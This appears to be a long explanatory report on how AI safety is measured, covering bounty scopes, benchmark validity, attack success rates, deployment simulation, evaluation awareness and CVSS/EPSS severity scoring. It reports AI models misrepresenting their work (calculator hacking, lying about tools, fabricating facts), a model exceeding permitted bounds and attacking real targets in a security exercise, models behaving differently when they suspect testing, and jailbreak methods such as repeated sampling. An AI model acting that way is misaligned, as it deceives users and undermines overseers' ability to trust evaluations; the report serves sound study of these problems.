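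### What AI companies accept as a vulnerability

AI companies narrow the definition of a failure in public when they decide which vulnerability reports they will accept. The percentages that Piao and colleagues reported for particular flaws come from small numbers, because only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies. These are the counts for some of the main ones:

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
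|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model by querying it | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

Companies are most willing to accept reports of flaws that threaten their own systems and intellectual property. Self-interest could explain this, but the companies also give practical reasons for excluding other reports. Google says that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI argues that problems with a model's behavior are not separate flaws that it can fix directly. Other companies exclude reports that nobody can reproduce consistently.

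These are fair reasons for not paying a bounty, but they don't justify leaving the failures out of a safety count. If a company receives 20 valid reports of data leaks and 80 of harmful answers, and accepts only the first kind, its total of 20 will be accurate but omit most of what people found. Eight companies, including OpenAI, accept reports about AI behavior through a separate, unpaid channel, and a total from the main bounty program would miss those reports too.

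Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to these companies, but only 5% of companies had policies that accepted reports about such problems. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because most of the incidents came from news coverage, which overrepresents failures that many people can see.

Some evidence suggests that companies are not only trying to keep their reported numbers low. Anthropic expanded its bounty program to cover jailbreaks, which can only increase the number of failures it knows about. Of 13 companies that set separate prices for AI flaws, nine paid more for them than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. The study could not observe private bounty programs or internal testing, so a company with a narrow public policy may still be looking hard for flaws.

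### Safety scores that rise with capability

A developer can also choose a safety test on which its models will improve just by becoming more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined models' results on general tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then measured how closely results on various safety benchmarks correlated with it. Some correlated very closely, including well-known tests of truthfulness and ethical judgment. A developer could therefore present a higher score on one of these tests as progress on safety when it had only made its model more capable. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. On a test of hazardous knowledge, by contrast, more capable models tended to do worse.

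A correlation can't show what a developer intended, although the term suggests deception. A benchmark that tracks capability may also measure a real benefit, since a model that gives fewer false answers about medicine is safer for patients. But a developer should compare models of similar capability before crediting its safety work for a better score. The particular correlations are now mainly of historical interest because they come from models available in 2024.

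*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) was a later attempt to avoid the problem by measuring honesty separately from accuracy. Researchers first ask a model neutral questions to find out what it believes, then pressure it to say something else. A model that gives a wrong answer it believes is inaccurate but not dishonest. Larger models were more accurate on this benchmark but not more honest, so a developer could not raise a model's honesty score just by making it bigger.

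### Choosing which results to publish

Selective publication can make a model that fails fairly often look safe. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 2% of prompts, and its developer runs ten tests of 100 prompts each. Any one test has a 13% chance of finding no harmful answers (0.98^100), but the chance that at least one of the ten finds none is 76%. If the developer published only that test, the reported number would be true, but a reader could not validly apply the rule of three to it, because the rule assumes that the test was not chosen for its result.

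Outsiders can't easily detect this from a system card. Kaur checked nine public documents about leading models and found only one measurement that gave exact numbers for both harmful results and trials. None of the documents gave the information needed to work out how similar the prompts were to one another. The review was preliminary and covered only harm rates, so the documents may contain other useful numbers.

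Readers can't apply the rule of three to a result of zero failures without knowing the number of trials. Developers already have this number when they write the report, so publishing it would take almost no effort. They may omit it out of habit rather than to conceal it, since a developer with a large, careful test would benefit from reporting its size.

Kaur proposes that developers register their tests in advance, stating the harms they will test for, the smallest harm rate they want to detect and the result that would stop a release. In the example above, readers would know that nine other tests existed. Registration works less well for red teaming, because a good red teamer changes plans after finding something unexpected. The developer could still register how much time the team will have and promise to publish the outcome.

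A developer also chooses whether to test a model before or after adding safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organization FAR.AI, argues that companies should report both sets of results. Testing beforehand shows what someone could do if they stole the model or got around its safeguards, and testing afterward shows how well the safeguards work.

FAR.AI gave four models a multiple-choice test of chemistry knowledge relevant to weapons, then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests. It used the first test as a substitute because it could not test the models without safeguards.

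| Model | Correct answers on the knowledge test | Dangerous requests the model complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

A successful jailbreak of o1 would probably be more dangerous than one of Gemini 1.5 Pro, because o1 had much more knowledge. A dashboard with only the last column would make the two models look about equally safe. These models are now old, and FAR.AI describes its cutoffs for acceptable risk as arbitrary, but the reasoning applies to any model.

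When FAR.AI reviewed company reports for o1's generation of models, OpenAI had published results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had published results from versions of Claude that rarely refused, and Google had published only results with safeguards in place. A company might reasonably worry that detailed results on raw capability would help attackers choose a model. FAR.AI's minimum demand is therefore only that companies disclose whether a model has crossed a danger threshold they set in advance.

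### Reporting duties and outside auditors

Until recently, US developers that found a serious problem could usually decide whether to tell anyone. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will add a 72-hour deadline for reports from January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. The act covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

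These laws give a company a stronger reason to record an incident it already knows about, because hiding it becomes an offense that an employee can report. The fines alone are a weak deterrent. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that New York's law covers. If a company expected a report to cost it $5 million in lost business, the fine would not make hiding the incident more expensive than reporting it, even if the state was certain to find out. The damage a cover-up does to the company's reputation may matter much more than the fine.

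It is less clear how reporting laws affect the incentive to look for problems. A company that never discovers an incident has nothing to report, so a reporting duty alone could discourage companies from looking. An auditor can counter this by checking whether the company searched properly. The laws also cover only critical incidents, so they probably won't apply to most of the jailbreaks and wrong answers on a safety dashboard.

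California's law could also reward vague commitments. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that it allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework. A promise to run a particular test before every release is much easier to violate than a statement that the company "may consider" more testing. Vague language was already common in the 12 frameworks they assessed, all of which date from before the law took effect, so the law did not create the problem.

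AI companies may hire outside auditors sooner than the Illinois law requires. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire them by December 31, 2026. The commitment is voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later. An audit of internal controls could confirm that a company follows its procedure for recording incidents without assessing the quality of its safety tests.

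If the new rules work, the number of recorded AI incidents will probably rise, as reported deaths did in English hospitals. The first increase would not by itself prove that models have become more dangerous.

### How well publication and audit discipline the numbers

Supporters of publication and independent audit accept that companies have an incentive to look safe. But they argue that a company is less likely to publish a misleading number if outsiders can check it, and that competitors and customers will punish companies caught misleading them.

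There is some evidence that public reporting helps hold companies to account. Because Anthropic published its Glasswing ledger, critics could find inconsistencies in its figures, and others could correct the critics. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. Public comparison also makes it harder to claim that a good practice is impossible. The median framework in their assessment scored 18%, but a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

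But the same study also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why, even though several groups were already publishing ratings. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero for internal audit. The study assessed documents rather than conduct, so some companies may do better or worse in practice than on paper.

BP's Texas City refinery shows that identifying safety problems does not ensure that anyone fixes them. BP learned from a 2002 study that the refinery risked a major accident, and a 2003 audit found its equipment in poor condition. In January 2005, consultants who had surveyed more than 1,000 employees reported an exceptional degree of fear of a catastrophe. The refinery's managers accepted those findings, but by the end of 2004 they had completed only 33% of the actions recommended in earlier process-safety investigations. The Baker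 panel also criticized BP's process-safety audits for relying on internal auditors and for focusing on whether the required systems existed.

An AI auditor with access to raw records could check reporting more directly. It could ask for a list of every safety test the developer ran on a model and compare it with the published results. It could also take a random sample of 200 user complaints, identify the ones that describe real failures and see how many of those failures are in the developer's catalogue. If 40 complaints described real failures and the catalogue contained 10 of them, three-quarters of the failures in the sample would have gone unrecorded.

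## Do pass rates predict behavior after release?

A developer can publish honest totals for every test it ran and still leave readers unsure how its model will behave after release. A pass rate is a good forecast only if the test includes the behaviors that will go wrong (coverage), measures the same thing in every model (comparability), and resembles real use (representativeness). The model also has to behave as it would if it hadn't noticed that it was being tested. Researchers call this noticing evaluation awareness.

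### Coverage

Most safety benchmarks test for problems their makers already knew about. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and sorted them with the Rumsfeld matrix, a grid from risk management that separates risks by how well people know and understand them.

| What people know about the risk | Benchmarks | Example |
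|---|---|---|
| They have confirmed it and know what triggers it | 170 | A fixed list of known jailbreaks |
| They expect it but do not know all its forms | 33 | A program that keeps varying jailbreaks to find new ones |
| Researchers have documented it, but safety tests rarely include it | 5 | Worse performance on data unlike the training data |
| Nobody foresaw it | 2 | Several models interacting, which can reveal herd behavior |

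The 2 in the last row is less damning than it looks, because a benchmark needs a rule for scoring answers, and it is hard to write one for a problem nobody has thought of. Red teaming and open-ended audits are better suited to finding such problems. Yu and colleagues also sorted the benchmarks by hand and describe their exact counts as indicative. Their review gives equal weight to a benchmark that every developer uses and one that nobody uses.

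More worryingly, only 72 of the benchmarks (34%) state which risks they leave out. Readers of the other 138 have to work out the gaps themselves. One large gap is that 143 benchmarks (68%) grade isolated replies to single messages, so a model that refuses a request at first but gives in after ten more messages would pass.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, calls this calculator hacking. OpenAI was not tracking the behavior when it released the model, so a perfect score on every existing test would have given no warning of it. It later turned out to be the most common misaligned behavior that the researchers measured in any of the models they studied.

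### When two attack success rates can be compared

Even for a risk that everyone tests, two published rates may measure different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for comparing attack success rates. Conceptual coherence means that the rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and measurement validity means that each rate accurately measures its own quantity. Red teamers often make comparisons as flawed as comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

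Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain request 1% of the time. Asking the same model 392 times instead of once raises a tester's chance of getting at least one harmful answer from 1% to 98% (1 − 0.99^392).

One study reported that its new jailbreak succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on only 31%. But for each request, the researchers sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings with the new method and kept the most promising of the 392, while they took only one response with the older method. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that these two success rates cannot establish which method is better.

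They also found that repeating a request can work about as well as a sophisticated attack. They sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open model, 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies turned up. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison that also counted the best of about 50 tries, the strongest of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model. The two studies used different graders, so the five-point gap is approximate.

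The number of attempts can change which model looks safer. If model A has a 1% chance of failing each of 100 requests, and model B always fails one request and never fails the rest, both have a one-attempt attack success rate of 1%. After 392 attempts per request, we would expect A to have failed about 98 requests at least once, and B still only one. The one-attempt rate better predicts what happens to people who ask once, while the many-attempt rate better predicts what a determined attacker can get.

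We can apply the same arithmetic to OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, which reported that the model resisted 99.79% of prompt injections in one test but had an 8.5% chance of failing at least once in 15 attempts in another. If each attempt in the first test had a 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3.1% of the time. Repetition explains some of the gap, and the rest probably comes from other differences between the tests, such as stronger attacks.

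Poorly chosen prompts can make a safety measurement invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one set of supposedly harmful requests included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, they judged that answering would clearly break the rules in one case, clearly would not in two, and was borderline in seven. A high attack success rate on such a list is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

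It can also fail because of the grader. The rate that a tester should expect to measure is

measured rate = (share of harmful answers caught × true rate) + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that each give harmful answers 50% of the time. A grader is right about 80% of each model's answers, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the grader catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones. For the second model, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. Real graders' error rates also differ between models. Researchers found that their graders often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of answering for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

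A developer that compares two of its own models with the same prompts, grader and number of attempts avoids most of these problems. It still needs to check a sample of the grader's decisions for each model, because the new model may write in a style that the grader scores less accurately.

### How far benchmarks are from ordinary use

The sample-size calculations for clean results apply only to prompts like those in the test, so it matters how closely a benchmark resembles what users send. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts averaged 0.18 to 0.19 when compared with one another, but only 0.055 to 0.057 when compared with the real queries.

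Some of this gap is unavoidable. Most people ask chatbots for help with things like emails and homework, so any list of harmful requests will differ from the average query. Real queries also vary so much that two picked at random might not be much more alike than a query and a benchmark prompt. Kaur's sample covers ordinary use and has no separate set of real attacks, so it can't show whether the benchmarks resemble what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of such attacks and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

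The measured distance shows that a benchmark failure rate is not a forecast of how often users will see harm. Yu and colleagues suggest making a rough estimate by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common those requests are in real use. Suppose a model answers 1% of requests for weapon designs and 10% of requests for forbidden sexual content. If weapon requests make up 1 in 100,000 queries and sexual requests 1 in 20, users will get weapon designs in about 1 query in 10 million and forbidden sexual content in about 1 in 200. The estimate assumes that test requests are as easy to refuse as real ones, which may not be true, and it ignores how bad each outcome would be.

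Testers may also test a different product from the one people use. They run most benchmarks through a model's programming interface (API), while most people use a chat window, where the company adds its own instructions, filters and web search. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 questions from two safety and bias benchmarks to GPT-5.3 Instant both ways, with and without search, three times each. Accuracy usually differed by only two or three percentage points between the API and the chat window. Turning on search lowered accuracy by up to eight points, and on one benchmark it changed whether the API or the chat window scored higher. Under some conditions, the model answered the same question inconsistently 21% of the time. The study covered only one model and two multiple-choice tests, but eight points is more than many of the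 improvements developers report between versions.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

The most direct way to find out whether a test predicts behavior after release is to make a forecast from it and check the forecast later. OpenAI's researchers have done this in a method they call deployment simulation. They take real ChatGPT conversations with the current model, remove identifying information, and cut each conversation off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply. An automated grader checks each reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the share of replies with each kind is the forecast. After OpenAI releases the model, the same grader checks its real replies.

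Eleven of the 20 categories cover disallowed content, such as hate and help with violent crime. The other nine mostly cover misalignment, such as inventing the result of a web search or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, held between August 2025 and March 2026. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively but fixed those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results.

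They compared the method with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that earlier models handled badly. OpenAI uses these prompts to measure many of the pass rates in its system cards, so the comparison also shows how well ordinary pass rates predict behavior after release, at least for disallowed content.

Pass rates predicted behavior after release poorly. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real conversations fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. For extremism, every model had a perfect score, so readers of a system card would have seen no change. The rate in real conversations was small, but it rose from about 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 with GPT-5.1, fell with GPT-5.2 and rose more than fivefold with GPT-5.4.

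In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

In only 13 cases, the simulation was right five times when the pass rates were wrong, and the reverse never happened. If the methods were equally good and the cases independent, all five would favor the same method about 6% of the time. Three of the five were the extremism results, which counted as misses for Challenging Prompts because its score never changed and so predicted no direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the pass rates in 7. If we also include the smaller changes, the simulation was right in 17 of 24 cases and the pass rates in 16.

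The extremism results matter because a test that every model passes is useless for forecasting. But they suggest that part of the problem was saturation, which a developer can fix by writing harder prompts. OpenAI also chose the Challenging Prompts to find weaknesses, and they can be good for that without predicting how a model will behave after release.

### What the simulation got wrong

Williams and colleagues also compared their method with a much simpler one, which was to assume that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had. These are some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

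| Behavior | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation did better than the simple assumption in the first three rows and worse in the last three. It did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score across all 20 was slightly worse. The researchers had predicted that the simulation would do better overall, but the results did not support this (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time.

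The simulation had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) emphasizes these categories because large changes matter most when a company is deciding whether to release a model. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because the categories that changed most are the ones where an assumption of no change does worst. A developer also can't know before release which categories those will be.

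The largest error was for calculator hacking, which the simulation underestimated by a factor of 21. It forecast that the behavior would become much rarer, but the rate roughly tripled. Williams and colleagues blame most of their large errors on differences between the simulation and the real product. When they simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, where the mix of users could not be the cause, they still got the wrong rates. They believe the main cause was using different software to run the model, which they have since changed. If so, future forecasts should be much better, but they need to show this on another release. Even without calculator hacking, the simulation's average score would have been slightly worse than the simple assumption's.

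Despite the paper's title, the researchers made only some of their GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release. They registered a first set on March 6, 2026, then improved the method and registered a second set in April, after the release but before seeing the results.

The second set of forecasts came closer to GPT-5.4's real rates than estimates from Challenging Prompts did in six of the nine categories that both methods covered (p = 0.047). After seeing the results, the researchers found and fixed an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates. The fix made their own method look less impressive, and they warn readers not to treat the result as confirmation. The first set of forecasts, made before the release, had no significant advantage (p = 0.13).

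The study also excluded traffic from business accounts, the API, the coding tool Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. Some of the most serious failures, such as an agent deleting a company's files, would happen mainly in the excluded products. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI's staff, a second model imitated the responses of the tools that the agent called. When the second model had enough information about the original session, a model asked to pick out the real session did no better than chance. This is promising, but the experiment tested how realistic the imitation was and did not test forecasts.

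An automated grader, GPT-5 Thinking, made every judgment before and after release. If it always misses some kind of misbehavior, the forecast and the measured rate will both be too low, but the forecast can still look accurate because the two match.

OpenAI says the method also can't measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. New kinds of misbehavior had to be more common to be discovered, occurring in about 1 in 35,000 replies, assuming the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times. A fault just below that limit could occur about 28,000 times in a billion replies. Other methods try to forecast rarer behavior from smaller samples.

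### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tries the same method with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Five OpenAI models wrote new replies in about 100,000 of the conversations, and the paper compares the rates of 19 kinds of misbehavior in those replies with the rates in real use.

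The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 could mean a real rate anywhere from about 1 to about 110 per 100,000. The forecasts can separate common problems from rare ones, but they are too rough to show that a developer has halved the rate of a problem. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents than for the others, probably because people rarely used chatbots as agents when WildChat was collected.

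An outside auditor could still learn something from WildChat. In a related test by Williams and colleagues, predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Evaluation awareness

Another advantage of replaying real conversations is that models rarely mistake them for tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as real use or evaluations. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests.

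A model that can recognize a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while working. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 27% of transcripts from tests for scheming and 0.018% of real conversations. Recognizing the test could change the result when the test measures honesty, though it does little harm on a math exam.

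The problem is much more obvious in newer models. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.2 went outside its permitted bounds in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

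The rate may have dropped from 39% to 3.1% because Anthropic trained the newer model better, because the model behaved well when it suspected a test, or both. Suppose Mythos 5.2 were just like Mythos 5, except that it never went out of bounds when it suspected a test. It would have to suspect a test in about 92% of scenarios to bring the rate down to 3.1%. If it suspected a test as often in Anthropic's scenarios as it did in AISI's (96%), suspicion alone could explain the whole drop.

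A different measure makes that less likely. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test shaped one of Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of audit transcripts. If suspicion prevented misconduct in only 43% of scenarios, the misconduct rate would have fallen to about 22%, and something else would have to explain the rest of the drop. Claude Opus 5.5 had a lower awareness figure, 36%, but went out of bounds in 3.3% of scenarios, about as rarely as Mythos 5.2. These numbers come from different tests, so the calculation shows only how much the conclusion depends on the measure of awareness.

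A model can also behave worse when it suspects a test. In July 2026, Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs of an AISI security exercise, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. A model that thinks its targets are simulated may take risks it would otherwise avoid, and a test would then overstate how badly it behaves in real use. But Mythos 5 also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people, so its belief in a simulation may have been partly an excuse.

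Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains why newer models behaved better in such tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). cheema argues that Anthropic should report how much this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behavior, and in which direction. Anthropic could estimate this by running each scenario in two versions that differ only in how much they look like a test. If the model went out of bounds in 3% of the obvious tests and 20% of the realistic ones, the published 3.1% would be far too reassuring.

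Until developers publish such comparisons, bad conduct in a test deserves more weight than good conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, since the model may also mistake real use for a simulation. Good conduct is weaker evidence when the model suspects a test, because it may be behaving well for that reason.

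It may become harder to measure whether models know they are being tested. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected. If a later model mentions tests in only 20% of cases, we won't be able to tell from its written reasoning alone whether it suspects tests less often or writes its suspicions down less often.

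## Do severity ratings track harm?

A developer that could forecast exactly how often its model will misbehave would still need to know how much each failure matters. One rude reply in 1,000 conversations is a much smaller problem than one set of working bomb instructions. Dashboards include severity ratings, which come from software security and are meant to show this difference.

### How CVSS produces a score

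The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Scores from 9.0 are critical, 7.0 to 8.9 high, 4.0 to 6.9 medium and anything lower low. An assessor answers a fixed set of questions about the flaw, and a formula turns the answers into a score. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* goes through the steps for version 3.1, which calculates impact and exploitability separately. For a flaw that affects only the component it is in,

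impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × V × X × P × U

score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0.56 if the loss is high, 0.22 if it is low and 0 if there is none. The other four values are larger when an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, the attack is simple, the attacker needs no account, and no user has to click on anything.

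If a flaw lets any stranger on the internet take complete control of a program, its impact is 5.87 and its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. These add up to 9.76, which rounds up to a score of 9.8. If the attacker first needs access to the machine, the attack vector value V (the first 0.85) drops to 0.55 and the score is 8.4.

The formula for a CVSS base score doesn't account for how many people use the program or whether anyone wants to attack it. A flaw can score 9.8 whether the program has 50 users or runs on every phone. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which publishes CVSS scores for CVEs, warns in *Vulnerability Metrics* that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." CVSS does have optional metrics for current threats and for a user's own systems, but NVD doesn't supply them. FIRST, the nonprofit that owns CVSS, says in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring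 System* specification that the default values for these metrics in version 4.0 assume the highest severity.

The formula's odd constants come from fitting it to expert opinion. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) explains that the maintainers of CVSS sorted some real flaws into five severity levels, chose a range of scores for each level and looked for an equation that would put each flaw in the right range. To check the result, 12 of the maintainers' experts compared 66 common types of flaw. The official scores were within 0.40 points of the nearest set of scores consistent with the experts' combined judgments, and the average difference was 0.13. The equation therefore reproduces its maintainers' opinions well, but the check did not compare those opinions with the damage that flaws cause.

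### Predicting which flaws attackers will use

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. Empirical Security, whose staff helped create the system, describes in *Introducing EPSS v4* how EPSS grew from a spreadsheet with 16 variables into a machine-learning model with more than 1,000. The company reports in *EPSS V5 Is Here* that the version released in June 2026 is 23% better than the previous one.

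In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) compared the two systems by reconstructing every CVE's scores as they stood 30 days after publication and taking the top 5% by each score. They then checked which CVEs were added over the next 180 days to the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA's) list of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

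| | Published mid-March to December 2025 | Published January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVEs in the comparison | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| CVEs in each top 5% | 1,919 | 758 |
| Later additions to CISA's list | 40 | 11 |
| Additions in the EPSS top 5% | 16 | 3 |
| Additions in the CVSS top 5% | 5 | 4 |
| Possible range for CVSS, depending on ties | 3 to 9 | 1 to 5 |
| Expected from a random 5% | 2.0 | 0.6 |

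Ties matter because so many flaws get the same CVSS score. In the 2025 group, 3,743 CVEs scored exactly 9.8, but there were only 1,678 places for them, which the researchers filled by publication date. Even the best possible choice would have caught only nine of the 40 flaws, compared with 16 for EPSS. In the 2026 group, a different choice could have put either system ahead. That result is also weak evidence because there were only 11 flaws to find.

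EPSS was far from accurate in absolute terms. Fewer than 1% of the flaws it selected joined CISA's list within the 180 days, and more than half of all the flaws that joined were in neither top 5%. The test also favors EPSS in one respect, because it counts any flaw that attackers used as a success, however little damage they did.

Other studies also find that EPSS is better than CVSS at selecting flaws that attackers exploit. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (Shimizu and Hashimoto, 2025) reports that attackers had exploited 4.9% of the flaws EPSS selected and 0.5% of those CVSS selected. Earlier research put the figures at 45.5% and 3.9%. The rate for EPSS was about ten times higher both times, but the percentages depend heavily on the data and on what counts as exploitation.

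An EPSS score can also go out of date quickly. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) converts the 30-day probability into a yearly one by assuming that it stays constant, and acknowledges that this is naive. One flaw in Martinuz and Ceravolo's data had a 3.5% probability a week after publication, which would come to about 35% over a year under that assumption. By day 30, its 30-day probability alone was 63.8%. Its CVSS score fell from 9.9 to 8.8 over the same period because the researchers switched to NVD's assessment once it was available. CISA added the flaw to its list less than three months after publication.

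### How often attackers use known flaws

Attackers are known to have exploited only a small share of published vulnerabilities. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, examined 1,061 vulnerabilities found with help from AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. He compares this with 1.4% for all vulnerabilities in the first half of the year and concludes that flaws found with AI are no more likely than others to attract attackers.

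The two percentages are less comparable than they look. The 1.4% is the number of flaws VulnCheck added to its own exploited list in those six months (495, whatever their age) divided by the number of CVEs published in the same period. The 1.3% covers a single group of flaws, many of which attackers had had little time to exploit. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Glasswing began only in April, and similar projects at Microsoft and OpenAI in May. The 1.3% is also based on only 14 cases, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

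More recent figures show the same gap between publication and attack. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that published vulnerabilities rose 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's list rose 37%. Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 vulnerabilities, of which it rated 85 critical, and attackers had used one by then. But Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of such figures, deliberately omits the ratio of exploited to published flaws. More organizations can now issue CVE numbers, so that ratio could fall even if attackers and software stayed the same.

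Exploitation can speed up even when the share of vulnerabilities exploited is low. Garrity found that the median time from a CVE's publication to evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

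### What "known exploited" can miss

A flaw reaches a list of exploited vulnerabilities only if someone notices an attack, works out which flaw the attacker used and reports it. Lists therefore differ greatly in size. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) counts 1,513 CVEs on CISA's list and 4,599 on VulnCheck's. Jacobs (2025) reports in *Introducing EPSS Version 4* that the data behind EPSS include evidence of attacks on about 12,000 vulnerabilities every month.

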